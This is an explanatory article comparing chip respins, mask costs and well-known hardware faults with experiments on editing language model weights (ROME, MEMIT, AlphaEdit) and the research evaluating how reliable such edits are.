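Some engineers think that even this saving is disappearing. One argues in the reader comments on SemiAnalysis that the masks for a respin on an advanced process cost nearly as much as a full set. The upper metal layers are still fairly coarse, but the lowest ones now need very fine patterns, and most repairs have to change those layers because they connect the wires to the gates. Without EUV, a fine layer may also need two or three masks because its lines are too close together to print at once, according to Semiconductor Engineering. EUV can often print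 such a layer with one mask, but that mask is expensive.

Part of the disagreement is over what "respin" means. The same commenter uses it for a revision of the transistor layers plus most of the lower metals, and agrees that metal-only revisions are cheaper and quicker. Another reader replies that most respins change only a few masks. According to a further comment, about 99% of the pattern on a revised mask stays the same. That saves design work, but the mask maker still has to produce a whole new plate, and writing it takes about 12 hours even on the fastest machine.

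The cost of a respin depends heavily on how many masks change. SemiAnalysis counts more than 60 layers in a leading-edge chip. As a rough estimate, if a $40 million set had 60 masks of equal price, each would cost about $670,000. Three new masks would then cost $2 million and nine would cost $6 million. A processor with 19 metal layers has at least 37 metal and via masks, and replacing all of them would cost about $25 million, more than half the price of the full set. The lowest layers cost more than average, so a small repair would cost more than these figures suggest, but still much less than a full set.

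Masks are a fixed cost, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips are made with them. A revision that cost $1 million would add $1 to each of a million heater chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithography consultant Harry Levinson gives the example of new electronics for the B-2 bomber, of which only 19 exist. Even with a few replacement chips, the same revision would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of each chip.

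### Weeks in the factory

Mask makers surveyed for *Battling Fab Cycle Times* needed between 7 and 13 days to make and ship a mask, depending on the process. The factory then takes one to one and a half days per mask layer, and wafers spend much of that time waiting for a machine.

Manufacturers can shorten the wait by holding some wafers back. According to a reader's comment on SemiAnalysis, they often stop most of the first wafers at the contact layer, when the transistors are complete but the wiring is not, and finish only a few for testing. If the tests reveal a fault that new wiring can fix, the held wafers get the revised wiring.

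A 28-nanometre chip might have 45 mask layers, 19 of them for its ten metal layers and the vias between them. New wafers would take 45 to 68 days, and the mask maker could produce the revised masks while the factory built the transistors. Wafers held at the contact layer would wait about a week for the masks, then need 19 to 29 days for the wiring, so the first corrected chips would be ready about three to five weeks sooner than on new wafers. Packaging and testing would add time in both cases.

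The number of revised masks makes little difference to these times. The factory has to print every layer above the lowest change, reusing old masks where the pattern is the same, so the poor routing for the heater chip would take about as long as the good one. A change only to the upper metal layers would be quicker, but only if the factory had held wafers at that later stage.

The held wafers can't be used if fixing the fault requires different transistors. If the repair uses a filler cell that needs new contacts, the wafers can be used only if the factory held them before making the original contacts.

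An all-layer respin has to start with blank wafers. After engineers redesign and check the chip, fabrication takes another three to four months for advanced chips, according to Wong and colleagues' figures.

### When a metal-only repair is not enough

Lee and Shin tested how often a small repair succeeds. They reserved two metal layers for repairs, routed the connections of the parts most likely to be faulty up to those layers, and added spare cells equal to about 12% of the circuit's area on average. They then inserted random faults, such as a missing gate or an extra wire, and tried to correct them by changing only those two layers.

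This worked for 84% of single faults and 72% of pairs. The success rate was lower with more faults, and in a circuit that computes MD5 checksums, where spare cells took up only about 3% of the area, it fell from 76% for one fault to 0.33% for five. These were small artificial faults, and a real design mistake can involve many gates at once. The cases that failed would need changes to the other metal layers or, if the spare cells were inadequate, to the transistors.

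A crowded area of the chip can run out of room for new wires before it runs out of spare cells, because existing wires already occupy most of the good routes and each repair takes up more of what is left. Tashdid, Saiham and colleagues (2025) warn in *ECOLogic* that changes beyond the available capacity cause congestion or make signals arrive at the wrong time. A repair may therefore be logically correct but make the chip too slow to sell.

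Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars in the market for AI chips. A company under that pressure might reasonably pay for nine new masks rather than wait a few weeks for its engineers to find a routing that needs only three.

### Old masks and sold chips

If the new wiring is worse, the manufacturer can go back to the old masks, if it kept them, or try a different correction from the same starting point. The transistor layers have not changed, so every spare cell is available again on the next wafer. But any held wafers that received the bad wiring cannot be recovered.

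A respin changes only newly made chips, so the company would have to replace the chips in heaters already sold, which could cost far more than the masks.

Tashdid and colleagues propose building a small area of reprogrammable logic into the chip, so that the manufacturer can send a correction to chips in use. Across six test designs, the combined chip averaged 90% of a conventional chip's speed. The designers would have to decide before tape-out which functions to put in the reprogrammable area. If they had left the heater's AND gate outside it, the old heaters would still not cut out at the safety limit.

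## Surveys and case reports of chip faults

Very few chips now go into production from their first manufactured version, an outcome engineers call first-silicon success. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people who work on chip projects. Only 5% of those who design conventional chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rest needed at least one respin.

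Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and checking chips, runs the survey with Wilson Research Group, a market research firm. In 2026, 320 of the participants worked on chips with fixed circuits, and the other 284 worked on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. A faulty FPGA design rarely needs new masks, so for these projects the survey tracks bugs that reach finished products. Of the FPGA participants who answered, 98% had let at least one non-trivial bug through.

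### Why chips need respins

Logic and functional flaws, such as the heater chip's fault, are the most common reason for a respin. In the *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020), design errors were the main source of such flaws, and many engineers complained of specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing.

Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as a sensor's voltage, contributed to 41% of respins in 2020. Safety features contributed to 11% and security features to 10%. These shares overlap because one respin can correct several flaws. The large analog share surprised Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, but it appeared again in the 2022 survey. According to Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2023), only about 16% of the analog cases involved the newest processes, at 7 nanometres or below, and the problem affected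 nearly half of the small designs, those with fewer than a million gates.

Clarke reported in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that logic flaws still led in the 2024 results but were stable or declining, while errors in yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), reliability, safety and security were rising. For 2026, Siemens EDA's summary adds firmware, power and timing to the list of contributors but does not rank them.

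### How much weight the 5% can bear

Five percent of 320 people is 16. If the 320 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between about 3% and 8%. That range is well below 14.4%, although the 2024 figure also has a margin of error.

The long-term decline is harder to judge, because the way of recruiting participants changed:

| Survey year | First-silicon success | Recruitment, according to Siemens EDA in 2026 |
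|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 32% | industry lists |
| 2022 | about 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | a commercial sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | a commercial sample provider |

Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises against treating results from before and after the change in survey methodology as measurements of the same population. It also reports that participants in 2024 skipped some questions unusually often.

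On this account, the 2024 and 2026 surveys are comparable. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 participants also came from industry lists. If that is right, the method changed between the two most recent surveys, which weakens the headline comparison. The passage closely matches the wording of the 2020 report, so it may be old text that nobody updated.

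The mix of projects surveyed also affects the success rate. Siemens EDA notes strong participation from teams that design processors and AI accelerators, which are some of the hardest chips to get right. Suppose that 20% of simple chips and 2% of accelerators succeed the first time. The success rate would then be 14.4% in a sample with 31% accelerators and 5% in one with 83%, even though neither kind of chip had become harder to make. A shift that large in two years is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline.

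Participants also report on their own projects, and several may work on the same chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design software company Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A team that planned to sell its second version, and does so on schedule, still lowers the success rate. A change to three metal masks also counts the same as a completely new set.

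Siemens EDA has a commercial interest in the 5% result, because a company alarmed by it might buy more verification software. It wrote the questions and analysed the answers itself. In 2024 it excluded its sales teams' customer list from the sample to limit bias, but the surveys up to 2022 recruited partly from members of Verification Academy, its training site.

Siemens EDA does not claim to know why the rate fell. Its *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that faults increasingly arise where hardware, firmware and other parts of a system meet, but accepts that each measure has more than one possible explanation. Clarke reports that projects using formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically, need fewer respins. This too may have another explanation, since teams that can afford formal verification may also have more experienced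 engineers.

The survey is good evidence that respins are common, but it doesn't show what a fault costs once customers have the chip. The main evidence on that cost is a handful of well-known cases. These are a poor guide to how often faults occur, because a company that quietly corrects a fault in its next stepping has little reason to announce it. Intel nearly did this with the Pentium division bug, the most famous chip fault.

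### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers faster than its predecessor by producing two bits of the answer at each step instead of one. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuits under a microscope, explains the method, which resembles long division except that each digit of the answer can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so it can pick each digit quickly from a table of 2,048 entries.

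If *r* is the remainder divided by the divisor, and *q* is the digit from the table, the next value of *r* is 4(*r* − *q*). The method works as long as *r* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. When *r* is 2.5, the correct digit is 2, which gives 4(2.5 − 2) = 2, within the range. Five entries in the Pentium's table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. In this example, a 0 makes the next value of *r* 4(2.5 − 0) = 10, and no later digit can bring *r* back into the range.

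One division that used a bad entry was 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The answer is about 1.33382, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.33374.

Intel blamed a script error that had left five entries out of the table. The microscope analysis instead found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect, and traced all 16 to a mathematical mistake in defining the table.

The fault affected about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. A user doing 1,000 divisions a day would encounter it about once in 25,000 years, but a program doing a million a second would encounter it every two and a half hours.

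Intel's own tests revealed the fault in May 1994. The company considered it trivial but corrected the design without telling customers. Intel changed the pattern of transistors that stored the table, so the correction was not a metal-only respin. The corrected circuit was also simpler, using 74 rows of transistors instead of 112.

That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong result where older computers gave the right one. After Intel's technical support dismissed him, he emailed magazines and colleagues. By the time the trade press reported the fault in November, Intel was already selling corrected chips.

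Intel offered replacements only to customers who could persuade one of its engineers that they needed accurate division. The public was furious. On 12 December IBM, which made a competing processor and stood to gain from the affair, stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip on request. It took a $475 million charge to cover the replacements and write off faulty stock.

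That money went on the faulty chips Intel had already made. Almost none of it can have gone on correcting the design, since the corrected version was already in production. Without Nicely's work on prime numbers, Intel might have paid for little more than the new masks, and few people outside the company would have heard of the fault.

### A leftover transistor in Cougar Point

In January 2011 Intel launched its new Sandy Bridge processors with Cougar Point, a chipset, or support chip, that connects the processor to disks and other devices. Cougar Point passed tests by Intel and computer makers, but the computer makers then found failures in more demanding tests. In the last week of January, Intel's engineers tested it again and traced the problem to a single transistor.

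Shimpi (2011), in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, draws on an interview with an Intel vice president to trace the fault to a transistor in the clock circuit for four of the chipset's six disk connections. The transistor received too high a voltage, so current leaked through it, and the leak could grow until the connections failed. High temperature and voltage speed up this ageing, so engineers could find in days a fault that a user might take years to notice.

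The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer had a purpose, so Intel could fix the fault with just a change to the metal that disconnected the transistor's voltage supply. Shimpi also reports that the first versions of the chipset did not have the fault. A respin introduced it in the B stepping, the only one Intel sold.

Intel stopped shipments and announced the fault on 31 January. It planned to deliver corrected chipsets in late February and return to full production in April, according to *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments* (Tom's Hardware). Four weeks is very fast for a respin, so Intel may have had wafers waiting with finished transistors but no wiring.

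Intel set aside $700 million for repairs and replacements, and Burt (2011), in *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money*, wrote that lost sales could bring the total to more than $1 billion. The reports disagree about how many chipsets had shipped. Shimpi says about 8 million, whereas Burt says about 100,000 when complaints began. The repair budget comes to $87.50 per chipset using Shimpi's figure and $7,000 using Burt's. Because $7,000 is many times the price of a motherboard, Shimpi's figure is much more believable as the number Intel expected to deal with.

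Intel expected about 5% of systems to fail over three years but could not tell which ones. For 8 million chipsets, that is 400,000 failures, so spending the whole budget would have cost $1,750 for each failure avoided.

Because the chipset was soldered to the motherboard, owners could not replace it themselves as Pentium owners could. A motherboard maker had to swap the chip or supply a new board. Laptops that used only the two good connections did not need repair, so Intel avoided calling the programme a full recall.

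### Blackwell's low yield

Nvidia found a fault in its Blackwell processors, which train and run AI models, before it began shipping them in volume. It had announced Blackwell in March 2024, and reports of a design flaw and a delay of several months followed in early August. In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the design had worked but the yield had been low, and that Nvidia was entirely to blame.

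Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask but did not explain the flaw, and reports of the cause differ. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* describes a problem in the package, which joins two large pieces of silicon. The package's parts supposedly expanded by different amounts as they warmed up, warping it, and Nvidia reportedly changed the chip's top metal layers and solder bumps. heise online's *Blackwell* repeats rumours that transistors had been packed too tightly and that the yield was below 10%. Changing the top metal layers would not fix crowded transistors, so at least one of these accounts is probably wrong or incomplete.

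At a yield of 10%, a factory makes ten chips for each one it can sell. The manufacturer bears the losses, and the chips that pass their tests work normally. Nvidia therefore had no units to recall, and it planned to ship some chips from the low-yield batches in 2024 to meet demand. Mass production of the corrected version was due to start in late October, about three months after the first reports. Tom's Hardware says that a new stepping usually takes about that long from identifying the problem to making the new chip.

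According to the same article, Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor took much longer to repair. It reportedly had 500 bugs and went through about a dozen steppings, five of which changed the base layers. A dozen steppings done one after another at three months each would have taken three years, so Intel presumably worked on some of them in parallel.

### Fixes for chips already in use

Some faults can be corrected or avoided without replacing the chip. This was already possible with the Pentium, although the correction had to go into other companies' software. A program could check each divisor before dividing and, if it was risky, multiply both the dividend and the divisor by 15/16. This leaves the answer unchanged, but the new divisor no longer leads to a bad table entry. For example, 3,145,727 begins 1.0111 in binary, one of five risky patterns. Multiplying it by 15/16 gives a divisor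 that begins 1.0110, which is safe.

In the worst case, a corrected division took about 80 clock cycles instead of 40. Most programs rarely divide, so they typically slowed down by 1% or less. Getting the correction into existing programs was harder, because many relied on code that their developers did not control. A cruder option in Windows switched off the Pentium's whole floating-point unit, which does arithmetic with fractions, and left the work to slower software.

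Intel's Pentium Pro, released in 1995, made processor bugs easier to correct. *a bug fix in 8086 microprocessor* (2022) describes it as the point after which a bug no longer always required new silicon. Microcode is a processor's built-in program, which lists the simpler steps that make up its more complicated instructions. The original microcode is fixed in the chip, but the computer can load a patch each time it starts. The patch disappears when the power goes off, so the change is easy to undo.

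A patch can change only what the microcode controls. If the fault is in the wiring of another circuit, engineers may still be able to avoid it by switching off a feature, provided the designers included a switch. The chip then works correctly, but the customer loses a feature they paid for.

AMD's Phenom, a four-core desktop processor launched in November 2007, had a well-known fault in how its caches (small, fast memories on the chip) handled a table that records where each program's data is. Rarely, the processor could use an outdated entry, which might crash the computer or corrupt data.

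New motherboard firmware avoided the fault by stopping the processor from caching those entries, which forced it to look them up in slower memory. AMD put the typical slowdown at about 10%, but reviewers measured much larger ones in some programs. Some motherboards let owners turn the workaround off, and a home user who had never seen a crash might reasonably have preferred the speed.

Server customers could tolerate less risk of corrupted data, and AMD held back general sales of the server version, which had the same fault. A new stepping, B3, removed the fault in spring 2008 without slowing the processor. Owners of the earlier B2 stepping kept their chips and still had to choose between a slower processor and a small risk of corrupted data.

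A patch can also arrive too late to prevent damage. In 2024 many owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors complained of crashes. Intel announced in July that faulty microcode was making the processors request too high a voltage, and later traced the instability to a clock circuit that aged prematurely under high voltage and temperature. It released a microcode patch in August to limit the voltage and another in September. Motherboard makers distributed the patches as firmware updates, which protected only the computers whose owners installed them.

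Intel's patches could slow or prevent further damage but could not repair a circuit that had already aged. The first of these processors had gone on sale in October 2022, so some had run at excessive voltages for almost two years. Intel extended the warranty by two years and replaced damaged processors.

The fault in the later processors resembled Cougar Point's, since in both cases too much voltage wore out part of a clock circuit. Intel needed new metal masks to fix Cougar Point because the wiring set the voltage. Microcode helped set the voltage in the later processors, so Intel could lower it with a downloadable update.

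### New masks or replacements

Unless a patch is good enough, a company that discovers a fault after shipping usually has to pay for new masks, whatever it does about the chips it has sold. The useful comparison is therefore between finding a fault before shipment, which means a respin and a delay, and finding it afterwards, which also means replacing chips.

Replacing *N* units at a cost of *c* dollars each costs more than masks priced at *M* dollars once *N* is greater than *M*/*c*. With Cougar Point's $87.50 per unit and the rough mask prices from the previous section, the two are equal at these numbers:

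| Masks for a leading-edge chip | Cost of masks | Replacements that cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Three metal-layer masks | $2 million | about 23,000 |
| Nine metal and via masks | $6 million | about 69,000 |
| Full set | $40 million | about 460,000 |

Cougar Point's 8 million units far exceeded all of these. Even a $40 million mask set would have cost less than 6% of the $700 million Intel set aside, and Intel needed only a metal change on an older, cheaper process.

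A company with few customers may spend less on replacing every chip than on making a new mask. For example, replacing 5,000 specialised chips at $87.50 each would cost about $440,000, while the rough estimate for one leading-edge mask is $670,000. But replacing a chip in a car or a satellite costs far more than replacing one on a desktop motherboard, if it is possible at all.

Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars in the market for AI chips, which suggests that Nvidia had much more to lose from Blackwell's late start than from the price of its masks. This also explains why Nvidia was willing to ship chips from batches in which most of the silicon may have been scrap.

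A patch for chips in use costs little more to send to a million computers than to one. But a patch may slow the chips, as one did for Phenom owners, and Intel still had to replace the processors that wore out before its patch arrived.

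## Experiments on editing a model's weights

A developer can change any weight in a model with a short calculation, so weight editing is the closest AI counterpart to moving one wire on the heater chip, which a downloadable patch cannot do. The hard part is knowing which weights to change, because no netlist shows which ones produce the wrong ferry time.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

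A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately and adds its output to that token's vector.

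In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model gave the right next word an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% when they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name.

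Meng and colleagues then ran the noisy prompts again but restored the original outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at a single token. This raised the probability most, to 15.0%, in the middle layers at the last token of the name. Restoring attention at the same token added only 1.6 percentage points. They call the procedure causal tracing.

They concluded that the middle MLPs work like a lookup table. The last step in an MLP multiplies a vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. On this view, *k* is a key that identifies the subject, and the result, *Wk*, is a value that holds facts about the subject. In the ferry example, the key would stand for the island and the value would include the wrong time.

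### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces *W* with a new matrix *W*′ that turns the key *k* into a new value *v*. They find *k* by running the model on several texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the results. They find *v* by adjusting the current value in up to 20 steps until the model gives the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes a phrase such as "The island is a".

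Many matrices satisfy *W*′*k* = *v*. ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored facts least. Let the columns of a matrix *K* be the keys already in use and the columns of *V* their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left *W* with the smallest possible total squared error, ‖*WK* − *V*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

*WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ.

The new matrix should minimise the same error while also satisfying *W*′*k* = *v*. The standard method for such a constraint adds an unknown vector *Λ*:

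*W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + *Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = *Λk*ᵀ. Because *C* is symmetric, this means that

*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by *k*, and requiring the result to be *v*, gives *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*). The full update is therefore

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The term *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and the current one. The row (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ determines how much of that gap is added to each key's value, and the denominator ensures that *k* gets all of it. The update is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row, so every key's value changes by a multiple of the same gap. Nobody can list all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from 100,000 vectors that the model produces when processing Wikipedia text.

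### An example with three ferries

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, and that *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Later layers treat the first number in a value as support for 22:00 and the second as support for 21:00, and the model outputs the time with the larger number.

The island ferry has the key *k* = (1, 0), so its value is also (1, 0) and the model wrongly answers 22:00. The developer wants the value *v* = (0, 1). The update adds the difference, (−1, 1), to any key's value in proportion to the key's first number. The table also shows a lake ferry and a river ferry, about which the model was right, and a later edit to the river ferry.

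| Ferry and correct time | Key | Original value and answer | After the island edit | After a further edit to the river ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island, 21:00 | (1, 0) | (1, 0): 22:00 | (0, 1): 21:00 | (0.64, 0.36): 22:00 |
| Lake, 21:00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1): 21:00 | (0, 1): 21:00 | (0.48, 0.52): 21:00 |
| River, 22:00 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6): 22:00 | (0, 1.4): 21:00 | (0.8, 0.6): 22:00 |

The island edit does not affect the lake ferry, because their keys do not overlap. The river ferry's key overlaps with the island's, so the river ferry gets 80% of the correction and its answer becomes wrong. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal vectors.

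The matrix *C* is meant to limit this damage, but it protects common keys more than rare ones. If the sample text had mentioned the river ferry 99 times for each mention of the others, the same edit would have left the river ferry at (0.78, 0.62), which still gives 22:00. The lake ferry would have moved to (1.30, −0.30), and its answer would have become wrong instead. Vectors in real models have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep keys apart.

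Subtracting the update restores *W* exactly, without the damage an ion beam leaves on a chip. Undoing an edit is less simple once someone has made another. If the developer notices the wrong river time and uses ROME to set that value back to (0.8, 0.6), the overlap means that this second edit also changes the island ferry's time back to 22:00.

If the developer then subtracts only the island update, the river ferry's value becomes (1.6, −0.2), which is neither its original value nor the one the developer chose, because the river edit corrected a side effect that no longer exists. Subtracting both updates restores *W*. To remove one edit and keep the later ones, the developer must return to the weights from before that edit and recalculate the later ones. In this case there would be nothing to recalculate, since the river time was right to begin with.

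A developer therefore needs a saved checkpoint and a complete record of the edits. Without a record, the developer may still find some clues in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one structure of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer.

### From one fact to thousands

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, so that the model could not have already learned the new answer. They edited GPT-2 XL 7,500 times, starting from the original weights each time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt.

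After the edit, the model rated the true answer as more likely than the new one in 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects that should not have changed, down from 78.1% before. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statement also succeeded every time, but it lowered this figure to 40.4%.

The edits sometimes changed more than the intended fact. After an edit that attributed the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city needs a separate edit to name the Space Needle as that city's landmark.

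ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and *R* holds the gap for each of them, the change to a layer is

*Δ* = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *C*₀ is a version of *C*, scaled to set how much the old facts count. MEMIT's edit is a compromise between old and new facts, whereas ROME's produces the new value exactly. In the ferry example, with *C*₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the island ferry only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

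After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts in GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the original in 98.9% of cases. For similar subjects, which the edits were not meant to change, the correct answer was more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on both measures, which is chance level because each test compares only two answers.

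Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to protect old facts more strictly. If the columns of *K*₀ are keys to protect, AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix *P* chosen so that *ΔPK*₀ = 0. A protected key then gives (*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, the same value as before. For a batch of edits, the change is

*Δ*′ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹,

where *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and *I* is the identity matrix.

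AlphaEdit can change a model only along directions that the protected keys leave unused. In the ferry example, it could protect the lake ferry and still correct the island ferry. If it also had to protect the river ferry, the two protected keys would cover the whole plane, and no edit would be possible. Real keys leave few directions completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if the sampled keys hardly use it. The exact protection they prove is therefore only approximate in practice.

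"AlphaEdit: Null-Space Constrained Knowledge Editing for Language Models" reports a test of two editing methods, AlphaEdit and MEMIT, with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The score for facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5% before any edits to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so even AlphaEdit did considerable damage to those facts.

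### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

ROME worked best on average in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also shown the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests whether editing an individual fact works better at the layer where tracing shows that fact depends most. Adding the tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

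The middle layers may therefore be a good default even for facts that tracing locates elsewhere. All the layers add to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Similarly, a chip engineer could leave the heater's faulty AND gate in place and add another gate after it that switches the heater off at the limit. This would make the heater safe without correcting the original mistake.

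*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about whether a high score on the usual tests shows that an edit has changed the model's memory, rather than only its answers to certain prompts.

### What else should change

An edit to the ferry time should also change answers that depend on it, such as the one about dinner at 21:30. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and reports that the leading methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to carry edits through to related facts using logical rules.

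Newer models may make this problem easier. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that older tests make a model complete a sentence with the final answer immediately. They instead questioned edited models in an ordinary chat, where the models could reason before answering, and had another AI model grade whether the answers agreed with the edited fact.

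On this test, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits and 6.4 without them. After the edits, 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got none. Of the correct answers, 81.3% worked through the steps in order. For example, an edited model might first recall that the last ferry leaves at 21:00, then conclude that dinner at 21:30 is too late.

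The edits also affected answers to questions they should not have changed. When Ye and colleagues asked something different about the same subject, the ROME-edited model favoured the inserted answer over the correct one in 67% of cases. In the ferry example, the model would give 21:00 as the time of the first departure as well as the last. The test used sentence completions, so the problem may be less common in chat.

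Ye and colleagues attribute part of this to the large step size for finding *v* that most later methods copied from ROME. That step size pushes the vector far outside its normal range. With smaller steps, MEMIT over-applied its edits less than did a more elaborate method designed to prevent that problem.

They also argue that an edit request specifies too little. In the ferry example, requiring (1, 0) to become (0, 1) determines only the first column of *W*′. The second column could be anything, and the choice affects every other ferry. An editing method has to fill in the rest by some rule, and researchers do not yet know which rules give sensible answers to new questions.

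A test can check only some of those other questions. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) slightly alter the vectors that represent a model's input to probe knowledge that no list of questions covers. They report that edits change this knowledge in ways the standard tests miss.

### More realistic tests

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the standard tests also exaggerate how often edits succeed. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions from existing quizzes and datasets, selected those a model got wrong, and edited the model to supply the right answers.

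Earlier tests gave the edited model two kinds of help that it would not get in real use. The tester fed it the correct answer one token at a time and asked only for the next token, so an early mistake could not lead to others. The tester also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut-off, edited models often gave a correct answer and then added errors. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

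Yang and colleagues removed both kinds of help, added normal instructions to the prompts and had another AI model judge the complete answers. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. WISE and GRACE store new facts in separate modules instead of changing the original weights.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
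| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The headline result is an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. This average covers six methods on an older model, Llama 2 7B, and is lowered by the very low scores of WISE and GRACE. ROME and MEMIT corrected between 55% and 69% of the errors across three models. That is far below what earlier papers reported, but a method that corrects over half of a model's mistakes in a few seconds each could still be useful if it did no other harm.

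### Damage from repeated edits

The last column of the table shows much worse results for editing. A developer would want to correct errors as users report them, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another to the same model. Afterwards, the models edited with ROME and MEMIT gave almost no correct answers. The fine-tuned model kept more of the new facts but scored only 0.4% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in a single batch, but no method scored above 30% for 1,000 edits, whatever the batch size.

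*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already described this decline. As edits accumulated, GPT-J lost earlier ones and made more mistakes on neighbouring facts. It lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed to prevent this kind of damage. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments with 2,000 edits, got almost the same success rates, and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one.

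| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

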